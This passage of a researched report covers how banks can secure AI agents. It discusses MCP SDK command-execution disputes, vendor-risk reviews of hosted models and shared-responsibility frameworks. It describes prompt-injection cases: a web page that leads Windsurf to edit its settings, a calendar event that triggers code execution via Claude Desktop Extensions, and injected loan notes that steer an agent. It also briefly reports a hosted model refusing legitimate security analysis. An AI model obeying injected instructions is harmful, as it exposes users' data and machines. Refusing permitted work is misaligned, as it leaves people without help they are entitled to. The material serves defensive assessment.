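| LangFlow | A settings function that needed no login | Probably still vulnerable | Protected, but users lose custom local servers |
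| Flowise | An option of a permitted program | Still vulnerable | Protected, but users lose custom local servers |
| Letta | An altered request for a type of server that the web page didn't offer | Probably still vulnerable | Protected, with little lost |
| Windsurf | A web page that led the agent to edit its settings | Probably still vulnerable | Protected only if the agent can't edit the register |

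A list of permitted program names is a poor remedy, as Flowise found. Programs such as npx and Python exist to run other code, so including them permits almost anything, while excluding them would block a large share of ordinary tool servers. Flowise is OX's best example of why developers can't solve the problem alone, but it is also evidence against such lists, which are one of OX's own proposals.

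OX Security wants the "dangerous mode" setting for commands that vary, but the SDK can't distinguish a varying command from a fixed one. OX's published sample code uses the setting with a fixed command. If developers had to switch it on to start any local server, they would copy the line from a tutorial and forget about it.

OX's other suggestion in the same post is better. The developer would register the permitted commands and their arguments, and users could only choose among them. The engineer with the laptop would write one extra line. Letta's developers, who apparently didn't mean to offer local servers on their platform, would have registered no commands, and the altered request would have failed. Developers of a product that deliberately offers custom servers would have to switch the protection off, but they would know they had done so, and a reviewer could search for the setting.

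This would break existing applications unless the maintainers introduced it gradually. It also wouldn't protect everyone "instantly", as OX claims it would, because each product's makers would still have to install the new SDK. Even so, it seems worthwhile. The maintainers can reasonably deny that their SDK has a vulnerability and still make it harder to misuse. A change proposed on GitHub for mcpc, a command-line program for using MCP servers, is a small example of this approach. When a user connects to all the servers in a configuration file at once, mcpc would skip the local ones unless the user explicitly asks for them.

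### Who governs MCP now, and what has changed

OX addressed its complaint to Anthropic, but Anthropic had already donated MCP to the Linux Foundation. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, a VentureBeat article, dates the donation to December 2025. *Everybody Wants MCP. Nobody Wants the Sandbox Bill* (2026) reports that MCP is now housed in the foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, which also involves OpenAI and the payments company Block and is backed by Google, Microsoft, AWS, Cloudflare and Bloomberg.

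Anthropic's staff are still prominent in the project's security work. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, adopted on 13 June 2026, names two facilitators for the project's Security Interest Group, both from Anthropic. The four other listed members come from GitHub, Nordstrom, Saxo Bank and Broadcom, and anyone may join. The group's remit includes isolating local server processes and finding ways for clients to verify the programs they start. It can review proposals and pass problems to working groups, but the SDKs have their own maintainers. The group's initial agenda included a draft proposal for verifying tool servers before use and an item on supply-chain integrity that nobody had yet volunteered to lead, but nothing on restricting which commands an SDK will run.

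The SDKs seem to have kept their design after April. As of August 2026, the security firm Cantina still described an official Python SDK that takes a command and a list of arguments and starts the process on the user's machine. Cantina also notes that MCP's guidance on setting up local servers calls for explicit consent and sandboxing.

The project's written rules have become much more detailed. Around April, Model Context Protocol's policy for the Python SDK explained how to report a flaw but not what counted as one. The current *Security Policy* covers the specification and all the official SDKs. The project accepts reports of authentication and authorisation bypasses, injection and memory errors, sandbox escapes, hijacked sessions, leaked tokens and access to another customer's data, if the cause is a flaw in the specification or an official SDK.

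Under this policy, the SDK doesn't defend the client and a local server against each other. They may run with the same privileges, so a malicious server can already execute code once someone starts it, and a malicious client already controls the server process it created. The maintainers treat a report as an ordinary bug if it shows only that one can crash or stall the other. The report stays in scope if an attacker can also reach the faulty code over a remote connection, or if the fault leads to a sandbox escape. Anyone who runs local servers with reduced privileges has to enforce that separation with other tools, because the stdio transport "is not a sandbox".

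This reasoning is sound for the two programs at either end of the connection, but it doesn't fully answer OX. In the partner-firm example, the attacker starts out as a third party who chooses which program becomes the server. A malicious server can do anything once it is running, which is a good reason to be careful about who may start one. The maintainers can still say that the application should decide who may start a server, but their argument about the two ends of the connection doesn't establish that.

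The policy's coordination rules would be useful if the maintainers ever accepted that such behaviour was a flaw. OX says that SDKs in different languages share the behaviour, and a fix to one would draw attackers' attention to the others. So the policy requires maintainers who receive a report to check whether it affects other official SDKs, and to work with those SDKs' maintainers to release fixes and advisories together. If the cause lies in the specification, they take it to the specification's maintainers. GitHub assigns the CVEs.

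### The NSA's guidance

In May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which advises organisations that use MCP. It doesn't mention the dispute, and each side can find support in it. The NSA calls the protocol's design "flexible and underspecified" and says that MCP has spread faster than its security model has developed. It considers MCP's security "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees", and asks for both clearer specifications and better coding. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, also allows for both kinds of fault, listing failures to validate input and failures in the design of trust boundaries as separate threats.

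Most of the NSA's advice is for the organisation that deploys the agent, which it tells to validate the parameters of every tool call against its context, run each tool in an operating-system sandbox, and send outgoing connections through a filtering proxy. The NSA also recommends scanning the local network for MCP servers set up without permission. The scan matters to the lender because an engineer can start a server in minutes, and it may still be running after she has forgotten it.

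The NSA is also concerned about approvals that become outdated. A user may approve a server when it does something harmless, and the server's operator can often give it new abilities later without asking the user again. A register of permitted commands wouldn't prevent this, because the command can stay the same while the program it starts changes.

### Other reports outside the threat model

In February 2026 the security company LayerX reported a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, which connect Anthropic's desktop application to programs and data on the user's computer. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes how a malicious calendar event could lead to code running on the user's machine. The user only had to ask Claude to check and deal with their latest events. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

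Anthropic declined to fix the flaw at the time. It told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model" and described the MCP integration as a local development tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Anthropic didn't dispute the facts, according to CSO Online's *Anthropic's DXT poses "critical RCE vulnerability" by running with full system privileges* (2026). The disagreement was over whether vendors should ship locked-down products or leave customers' security chiefs to change the settings.

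Anthropic's position is easier to defend against OX than against LayerX. A developer who passes a stranger's text to the SDK has made an avoidable mistake. The user in LayerX's example chose extensions that may each have been harmless, and the attacker only needed to get an event into her calendar. She agreed to let Claude read her calendar and run programs, but probably never considered that the first permission would let a stranger use the second. Apache Magpie's maintainers treat outside text that steers the agent as one of the main threats they defend against. Anthropic may exclude this threat for a tool aimed at developers, but people who use the tool to manage their calendars need to know about the exclusion before they install anything.

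Makers of coding assistants often rely on consent too. OX Security found that Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot could also be led to change their MCP settings, but only after the user took at least one action. Their makers don't regard this as a vulnerability, because the user allowed the change. Only Windsurf, which required no user action, got a CVE. OX objects that users may approve a change without knowing what it contains. How much they know depends on the prompt, which differs between assistants. According to OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, Copilot showed an explicit warning. Approval means more when the prompt shows the exact command and explains that it will run on the user's computer than when it only asks whether the assistant may edit a file.

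### No CVE and no alert

When maintainers reject a report as intended behaviour, their users usually get no warning. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* points out that the protocol itself has no CVE. A dependency scanner therefore doesn't flag this behaviour in the SDK, whether the application starts one fixed program or lets anyone on the internet choose which program it starts.

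This is consistent with the CVE rules, because developers can use the SDK securely, but it leaves large gaps. Users of LiteLLM could get an alert and install a repaired version. OX's advisory lists no CVE for LangFlow or Letta, although both had the same weakness. LangFlow's maintainers took from 11 January to 18 March to acknowledge OX's report directly. LangBot, a chatbot platform, has a CVE, but TridentStack's *CVE-2026-54449* lists no fixed version. The lender couldn't expect a CVE for the same mistake in its own private web service either.

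A safety wrapper that checks tool calls wouldn't catch the harmful command either, because the command runs while the application is connecting to the server, before the model makes any tool calls. An operating-system sandbox could limit the damage if it covers the process that starts the server.

OX Security advises companies to set up a process for tracking unresolved upstream problems, and the NSA recommends following vendors' advisories and public issue trackers as well as CVEs. More directly, the lender can search its code for every place that starts a local MCP server and find out who can change the command or its arguments. If only its engineers can, through reviewed code, it needn't do much more. If staff at partner firms can, it should limit them to a short list of complete commands, or accept only remote servers. Archestra's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* recommends remote connections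 for any service with several users, because stdio assumes a single trusted caller. If it used them, the lender would have to authenticate those connections and make sure its server rejects requests for local ones, which Letta's server did not do.

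## How do vendor-risk processes assess a hosted language model?

Apache Magpie's maintainers trust a model provider to keep data private, and most other makers of wrappers never state how far they trust one. Either way, the deployer has to find out whether the provider can be trusted. A bank does this through its vendor-risk process, also called third-party risk management, which covers how an organisation assesses, contracts with, monitors and eventually leaves its suppliers. A hosted model is difficult to put through this process because its behaviour can change with a new version, customers can't inspect it, and two apparently separate suppliers may both depend on it.

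Suppose the lender from the earlier example is a US national bank, which means the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises it.

### What the supervisors expect

In 2023 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued joint guidance on suppliers. The guidance has five stages, according to Reg Report's *Guidance for risk management in third-party relationships issued by agencies* (2023): planning, due diligence and selection, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring, and termination. On 11 September 2026 the three agencies and the credit union regulator, the NCUA, proposed a replacement. They have extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance remains in place until they finish the replacement.

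The proposed guidance would leave more decisions to the bank. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that it omits the 2023 lists of factors to consider in contracts and monitoring, and that examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. Neither version is binding, but a bank stays liable for what its suppliers do when they carry out regulated activities. The agencies also keep the power to act on what the proposal calls "unsafe or unsound practices" (quoted in National Law Review's *New Proposed Risk Management Guidance*).

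Lawyers disagree about whether the proposal loosens or tightens the rules. National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) calls it a deregulatory rewrite. *Banking Agencies Propose More Prescriptive Third-Party Risk Management Framework*, on the same site, argues that the proposal is stricter than it looks because it describes in some detail what a board-approved policy should contain. The disagreement probably matters little to the lender, which may choose how closely to examine its model provider but needs a written reason for the choice.

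US supervisors also have separate guidance on models, mostly meaning statistical ones such as credit scores. On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced the 2011 version, which banks knew by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies promised to ask banks for information about their use of AI "in the near future", but the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) listed no such request as of 13 November.

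On 4 November the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners. In it, the OCC accepts that ordinary vendor due diligence and security reviews may miss AI risks, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). An existing supplier can change the underlying model or introduce an agent without a change to the contract. The framework also lists prompt injection as a threat. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, but the lender's examiner may well ask the questions in it. State examiners, whose agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, got their own set of questions, documents and risk tiers in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

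Credit unions are in a weaker position. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2025 (GAO-25-107197) that the NCUA had no authority to examine the technology companies that credit unions depend on. A credit union that runs the same agent as the lender must therefore rely more on its own checks.

### Inventory

The lender first needs to know which models it uses. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, describes a catalogue of approved models with their versions, configuration and limits on use. For the loan agent, a useful entry would record the provider, the exact model version, whether requests go directly to the provider or through a cloud host, what customer data the requests contain, and which employee may change any of this.

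The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide*, published in April 2026 for hospitals and other health-care organisations, warns that many of them work from incomplete or outdated vendor inventories. It adds that vendors don't report AI-specific risks such as the leakage of training data. The council recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose more, and tools for finding hidden dependencies.

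Hidden dependencies are common because AI is often built into another product. According to UiPath's *Getting started*, the company's automation software uses models from providers such as Azure OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A lender that records only "UiPath" won't know that its customers' data may reach one of these providers. An inventory built from invoices will include the model provider, which bills monthly, but will miss the SDK and the safety wrapper, which are free.

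Under the proposed US guidance, an inventory "may be useful", and banks may decide not to keep extensive records of suppliers that pose limited risk, such as those for clerical tasks. This avoids unnecessary work on suppliers such as office cleaners. It is riskier for software, because an update can add an AI feature to a clerical tool that sends documents to a company the bank has never assessed.

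### Rating the use, not the supplier

Once the lender has its list, it decides which entries need close attention. Under the 2023 guidance, it should apply stricter oversight to suppliers that support "critical activities". The proposal would replace that criterion with the size and likelihood of the harm. A relationship would be higher-risk if its disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of law or regulation, or had a material likelihood of causing material harm to the lender's finances.

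Assessing a vendor by the disruption an outage would cause suits a payment network better than a language model. If the lender's model provider has an outage, customers phone instead, and the disruption lasts an afternoon. The model can do much more harm while the service is running normally, by following instructions injected into a note and requesting the wrong customer's file. The lender should therefore assess what could happen if the model misbehaves, as well as if the service stops.

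Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists factors that examiners may consider under the OCC's framework, including whether an action can be reversed, how much the system may do on its own, how sensitive the data are, and whether the model comes from a third party. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The framework has four illustrative tiers but no scoring formula.

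One provider can therefore need several ratings. The lender might use the same hosted model to tidy up internal memos and to run the loan agent, and the first use hardly needs a review. The rating also goes out of date when the lender's engineers add a tool. An agent that could only propose a new payment date poses a different risk once it can change the date itself, even though nothing about the provider has changed.

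### Due diligence on a supplier nobody can visit

In practice the lender reads documents, because it can't visit the provider's data centre or inspect the model's weights. The US agencies acknowledge in their proposal that a newer supplier may not allow visits or may be unable to share some information, and that other factors may make up for this.

| Document | What it can tell the lender | What remains unknown |
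|---|---|---|
| Independent security audit report | Whether controls on access and software changes worked during the audit period | Whether the model obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's record |
| Retention and training terms | How long the provider promises to keep prompts, and whether it may train on them | Whether the provider keeps the promise, and whether the lender's own account has those terms |
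| List of subcontractors | Which companies may handle the data | Which of them handled a particular request |
| System card | How the provider tested a model version before release | How that version behaves with the lender's instructions and tools |
| Model retirement notice | When a version will stop working | Whether its replacement will behave the same way |

Audit reports are the most respected of these documents and the easiest to misread. For a SOC 2 report, a common type, an independent accountant examines the controls a company says it has. In the fuller version, the accountant also tests whether those controls worked over a period of months. Prompt injection doesn't break any of these controls. When an attacker's note gets the model to email a file, nobody has stolen a password and every server is working as intended. A provider could therefore have a clean report even if its model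 follows such instructions every time.

The report is still useful as evidence about whether intruders or careless employees can get at stored data, which a wrapper on the lender's machines can't observe. But it is no substitute for evidence about the model's behaviour, which the lender can gather for itself.

Questionnaires have a similar weakness, and the supplier fills them in. If the lender asks whether the provider tests for prompt injection, the answer will be yes. The makers of the weakest and the strongest models in Kodathala's tests could presumably both have given that answer. The lender would learn more by asking for the attack success rate on a named model version, the kinds of attack, the tools the model had, and whether the testers could adapt their attacks after a failure. A system card may contain some of this, but the provider's testers didn't have the lender's payment tool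 or its free-text notes field.

Reviewers also need to read documents about location carefully. Databricks, which resells access to hosted models, warns customers that a table of regional availability shows where they can use a model, not where their requests are processed. UiPath offers some models as "global deployments" with no guaranteed processing region, but withholds these from customers with strict residency requirements. A lender that had promised to keep its customers' data in the country could break that promise by selecting the wrong deployment option.

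Banks that use the same provider all read the same documents and send it much the same questionnaire. The FDIC is reportedly considering an industry body that would set common standards for suppliers and certify them, and the proposed guidance would let banks draw on consortia and standard-setting organisations. A provider that ignores one small bank might open its test results to a shared assessor that represents hundreds, and the assessor could afford specialists in attacking models. But if the assessor missed a weakness, all those banks would miss it too. A certificate also could not cover what each bank connects to the model.

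There is little published evidence on how thoroughly firms do any of this. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) draws on consultation with its members and a discussion among banks, AI and cloud providers, and current and former regulators. It contains useful industry recommendations but doesn't measure what banks check before they deploy a model.

### What to put in the contract

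A bank's lawyers can ask for contract terms that make up for some of these gaps. The law firm Polsinelli, whose advice appears in PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*, suggests adding an AI addendum to existing contracts. It would define permitted uses, limit training on customers' information and cover any other providers the supplier relies on. It would also require notice of incidents and material changes, and set out audit rights, cooperation with investigations and liability for errors.

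Notice of changes matters most for a hosted model, but a clause that covers only "material" changes can easily miss ones that affect the lender. A provider may not regard a small update to its safety training as material, yet that update could alter how the loan agent phrases its tool requests. The lender would do better to ask for a fixed version with a minimum period of notice before withdrawal, which avoids arguments about what counts as material.

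A mid-sized bank may not be able to get such terms from one of the largest AI companies. The agencies expect some risk to remain when a bank lacks negotiating leverage. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) adds that a bank may accept residual risk where it has few alternatives. This is realistic, but the lender should do more than record its acceptance. If the provider won't promise enough about the data, the lender can send less of it, for example by replacing the account number and name with a code before the record enters the model's context.

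Apache Magpie's register of approved models is an example of how to connect contract terms to an actual system. It is a text file in which each project lists the models in use. For direct calls to Anthropic's service, Magpie's *Privacy-LLM setup* asks for an agreement that the provider will neither keep the data nor train on it. The entry must identify the API key (the account credential) that the agreement applies to, the date someone confirmed the agreement in Anthropic's console, and the approver's initials. For Amazon's Bedrock service, the entry also records the region and the clause of the service terms that someone reviewed.

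Tying a zero-retention agreement to an API key is a good idea, because a company may have one while one of its teams uses a different account that the agreement doesn't cover. Reviewers can't detect this from the contract alone.

Magpie's check on private mail refuses any model that is missing from this register. The maintainers are concerned that somebody might add a second model to save time and change who can read the private mail without anyone having decided to. The refusal makes this visible. Separately, a program replaces the personal details of third parties named in a security report before any model receives the report, even if the project uses only one provider.

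The register has two weak points. First, the program can read an entry but not the contract behind it, so a project could list an agreement that lapsed last year. Second, Apache Magpie approves Claude Code by default with no contract on record, although its requests go to the same company whose direct service requires a zero-retention agreement. The maintainers chose this in May 2026 as a working position, and they say they will narrow it if the Apache Software Foundation's lawyers require an agreement. A bank shouldn't copy this default, because it leaves the most common setup with the least evidence behind it.

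### A fixed version and a repeated test suite

Monitoring an ordinary supplier means watching its service levels, finances and audit reports, but these don't show when a model has started to answer differently. The lender can address much of this problem by pinning the model version and running its own tests.

Many providers let customers request a dated version of a model instead of the newest one. The lender pins one of these versions, much as it pins a software package. It then writes test scenarios based on the agent's real work but with invented customers, such as a borrower who wants to move a payment, a borrower who asks about someone else's loan, and a record with a malicious note in it. The lender runs each scenario with the agent's real instructions, tools and wrapper, and repeats it several times because a model can give different answers to the same input. It uses the results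 as a baseline. When the provider releases a new version, the lender runs the scenarios again and switches only if the new version does well enough. It should also retest the pinned version periodically, since the provider can still change the filters and other software around the model.

The *Threat model* for Lending Agent, a loan-application assistant for UK brokers, calls the provider "semi-trusted", meaning that Lending Agent's makers assume the provider is honest but treat the model's output as untrusted text. They keep the prompts under version control and replay a representative set of scenarios against any new model version before adopting it. They also keep the model out of the most important decisions. Ordinary code calculates eligibility and price from structured fields, and the model has no tool that submits an application, so a faulty version that passes the tests could confuse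 a customer but could not grant a loan.

The makers list an unannounced change in the model's behaviour among the threats. The replay helps less here, because nobody can test a change in advance without knowing about it. Output validation has to be the main protection until the next periodic run.

A clean test result is stronger evidence when it comes from more tests. Suppose the lender tries 300 injected notes and none succeeds. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the probability of 300 failures would be (1 − *p*)^300, which is below 5% only when *p* is above about 1%. The lender can be fairly confident, then, that fewer than one such note in a hundred would work. An attacker who could submit a thousand notes might still expect several successes. Real attackers also change their wording when an attempt fails, so their success rate could be much higher than tests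 with a fixed list of old attacks suggest.

Small suites are also poor at detecting gradual change. If the old version fails 4 of 200 scenarios and the new one fails 8, the difference could easily be chance. A suite of that size reliably catches large breaks, such as a model that now refuses to discuss late payments or sends arguments that the SDK can't read. The lender should decide in advance which failures block the new version outright, such as a single request for the wrong customer's record, and which call for more tests, such as a slight drop in helpfulness.

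Bias is even harder to assess. Lending Agent's makers cite the UK's Equality Act, under which a neutral-looking practice may be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without good justification. Their replay system can rerun a conversation with one detail changed, and they recommend monitoring outcomes in production. They concede that if bias is built into the underlying model, the broker depends on the provider's evaluation. This seems right, though replaying conversations at least lets a broker find the effects that matter in its own business.

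A lender that pins a model version may miss improvements in the next one, such as better resistance to prompt injection, just as it misses a package's security fix during a cooldown. It also cannot keep the pinned version forever, because the provider will eventually withdraw it. Magpie's sample entries name a model version dated October 2024 but have no field for the provider's withdrawal date. The lender should add that field and start moving to a new version early enough to allow for at least one failed attempt before that date.

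### Passing the SDK to the broker

Lending Agent's makers also consider the risk of a malicious update to Anthropic's SDK or another dependency. They pin versions, review updates and keep a list of the software's components. They describe the remaining risk as a generic supply-chain risk of web applications, "best treated by the broker's existing third-party risk programme".

A broker's vendor-risk programme may not be ready to take on responsibility for dependencies, because such programmes are built around companies that sign contracts and answer questions. The broker would probably list Lending Agent's makers as a supplier and Anthropic as the makers' own supplier, but omit the SDK, a free package that the makers chose. If the broker then asked the makers how they manage their dependencies, they could point to the sentence that makes them the broker's responsibility.

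The risk may also be larger than the makers suggest. They consider an SDK that leaks prompts or alters the model's replies, and note that the application holds no banking credentials. But the SDK presumably runs on the application server, where their threat model treats code as trusted. A malicious version might not need to persuade anyone through the model's replies, because it would already be running in the trusted zone that writes the application records.

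The broker can close this gap with a contract that requires a component list with each release, the name of whoever watches for security advisories, and a maximum time for installing an urgent fix. The makers would still do the work, since they are better placed to do it. A yearly supplier review would have come far too late for flaws like CoreBreak.

### Exit and concentration

The last stage of the process is leaving the provider, and for a hosted model there is little evidence about how well that would go. A provider can give notice that it is retiring a model and promise to delete stored data, but the lender cannot tell from either whether another company's model can do the job.

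Most SDKs can connect to several providers, but the lender has tuned its instructions and tools to one model, so switching may break parts of the agent. The lender's best preparation for switching is its test suite. If it runs the suite on a second provider's model twice a year, it knows roughly how much would break and how long the repairs would take. It also needs a plan for the first day, when neither model is available. Lending Agent argues that an outage is not a safety problem, because the loan application just stops progressing. That is fair for a new loan, but a borrower who needs to move tomorrow's payment may incur a late fee unless someone answers the phone.

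A second model helps less if it shares a dependency with the first, and even two different models may run on the same cloud host. Most agents are built on a few model families, so the lender's own agent, its fraud-detection vendor and its help-desk software could all depend on the same one. A single failure would then stop all three, even though each looked tolerable when the lender rated it alone. The lender can identify these shared dependencies if its suppliers disclose what they use, but it can't do much about an entire industry's dependence on a few companies.

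US, British and European regulators are questioning banks about AI agents, outside providers and recovery plans, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times. In the US, the bank regulators issued a tougher joint statement on core processors alongside their lighter supplier guidance. Core processors are the few companies that run the account systems of most small banks. The regulators reasoned that small banks can't easily avoid these companies, so supervisors should deal with them more directly. Model providers could soon be just as hard to avoid, but the statement doesn't cover them.

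The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is binding and goes further. It requires banks and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Before signing a contract that supports a critical or important function, a firm must consider whether it is becoming too dependent on one supplier, and it must have a strategy for leaving. European authorities can also directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. These rules work reasonably well for keeping an inventory of hosted models and planning an exit, but they don't cover how a bank should judge a model's behaviour.

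### When a customer had to stop using Claude

In 2026 a US defence department order tested suppliers' exit plans. The department had been using Anthropic's Claude under terms that restricted some uses, and in January it decided that AI contracts should permit "any lawful use". Anthropic loosened its terms but refused to drop its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March the department formally determined that Claude posed a supply-chain risk. Three days later it ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

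President Trump had already told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. Mondaq's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) reports that several began doing so immediately. The department's contractors couldn't use Claude in their defence work either, though Microsoft said it would keep working with Anthropic on other projects, according to Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label*.

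No audit report or system card would have warned these customers, because the service was running and the dispute was about terms that both sides could read. Six months is also a short time to replace a model in a tested system, especially for a contractor that first has to find out which of its suppliers use the model.

Two courts have since ruled differently under different laws. In August a federal judge in California held one version of the designation unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she found the department's continued efforts to work with Anthropic after the designation inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority reasoned that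 Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits by training the model, so the department could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage". The dissenting judge answered that Congress wrote the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that is open about its safety restrictions.

The majority's point about training matters to ordinary deployers whichever view of the law prevails. A provider's usage policy can take effect through the model's refusals as well as through legal action. Magpie's maintainers encountered a mild form of this when a hosted model refused to do security analysis. The lender should read the policy during due diligence, then add a few legitimate but sensitive requests to its test suite, such as a borrower's question about bankruptcy.

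The appeals court's ruling leaves the department free to exclude Claude from its contracts, but Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) advises contractors that they have to remove it only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*), and the government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Because the outcome is uncertain, a contractor needs to know now which of its products contain Claude, including those it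 buys from others, and what it would use instead.

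## Do shared-responsibility frameworks give each duty one owner?

A bank that has vetted its model provider must still settle which security duties belong to the provider and which belong to the bank. Shared-responsibility frameworks are published schemes that assign these duties to suppliers and customers. Several for AI appeared in 2026, and they build on an older scheme from cloud computing.

In the cloud model, the supplier secures the service and the customer secures its own use of it. CloudPassage's *Shared Responsibility Model Explained* (2020) describes how a company that moves its applications and data to the cloud keeps some of the security work. How much it keeps depends on what it rents. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents machines and looks after nearly everything that runs on them. With platform as a service, the supplier also manages building blocks such as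 databases or hosted models. With software as a service, the supplier runs the finished application. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Burdens and Benefits of Shared Security Responsibility Model (SSRM) in Cloud Computing* lists the clear assignment of duties across these three services first among the model's benefits.

In June 2017, Deep Root Analytics, a data firm, exposed the records of 198 million American voters by misconfiguring its AWS storage. Pik (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained* that AWS offered access controls that would have prevented the leak, but the firm hadn't turned them on. Under the shared-responsibility model, this duty was easy to assign because one party controlled the setting. Responsibility is harder to assign for the lender's agent, because its model may follow an injected note even when every setting is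 correct, and what happens next depends on the SDK, the wrapper and the credentials the agent holds.

### One accountable party per activity

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) has the strictest rule, which is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity". The accountable party answers for the result, while a "responsible" party does the work and others support it. The accountable and responsible parties can be different companies. The framework divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider.

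The Coalition's detailed tables follow the rule of one accountable party for each activity. Three of them, covering 12 activities, include a column for "agentic providers", the Coalition's term for makers of agent platforms and frameworks. The lender built its own agent, so it is both the application developer and the deploying organisation, and it is accountable for seven of the 12 activities. The model provider is accountable for four and the cloud or platform provider for one. The agentic provider has a "support" role in all 12 and is accountable for none.

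Other parts of the framework don't fit this. The Coalition's list of roles gives makers of agent frameworks "primary responsibility" for safety controls around tool execution. The Coalition also drops its rule for the agents that act with the least supervision. It sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, and at the top two, where people step in only for exceptions or review the work afterwards, the agentic provider "assumes shared accountability" with the application developer.

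More seriously, a summary table marks all five layers as "provider-managed" for every type of service, and for rented machines it also marks all five as "customer-owned". The Coalition defines "provider-managed" as the provider owning and operating the layer, and "customer-owned" as the customer having full accountability for it. The labels probably mean that each side manages its own portion, and the longer descriptions later in the framework support that reading. But a contract for rented machines that copies only the summary table would assign every layer to both parties.

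The Coalition's main worked example is an injected instruction that gets past a chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for isolating customers from each other, and the application developer for guardrails, input checks and limits on data access. The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and having an incident procedure. This division is sensible, but it splits the protection among four parties and makes none of them accountable for the chatbot's overall resistance to injection.

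In the second example, from the announcement by the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), a financial firm's agent negotiates contracts with suppliers. The agentic platform's provider is responsible for the engine that coordinates the agent's steps, the application developer for its guardrails, and the firm for its business rules and for deciding when a person must step in. The Coalition sensibly argues that the firm should decide beforehand who owns the failure if the agent accepts terms it had no authority to accept, but the example doesn't name that owner.

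### Two hundred and forty-seven controls

The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit that publishes security standards for cloud services. Its AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of safeguards, and the current version has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Each control has an ownership entry, and the Alliance divides ownership among five roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. An orchestrated service provider supplies AI platforms and orchestration layers that integrate and govern models (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)*).

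The Cloud Security Alliance doesn't aim for one owner per control. Its input validation control, for example, calls for filtering or blocking hostile inputs, and the shared guidelines apply to all four kinds of provider. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* ask the customer to check the providers' mechanisms. Responsibility for sandboxing is divided the same way, with the customer relying on audits or requests for documents. For the control on agents' security boundaries, the Alliance gives "all actors" the same eight steps, from defining each agent's access to testing whether the boundary holds. The *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) repeat these steps and add one about isolating the environments where providers train their models.

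Giving the same duty to more than one party has some value, because a second filter may catch what the first one misses. But the lender still has to work out for itself which party must define the boundary. In practice the lender must do it, because a model provider can't decide which customer records a loan agent should read.

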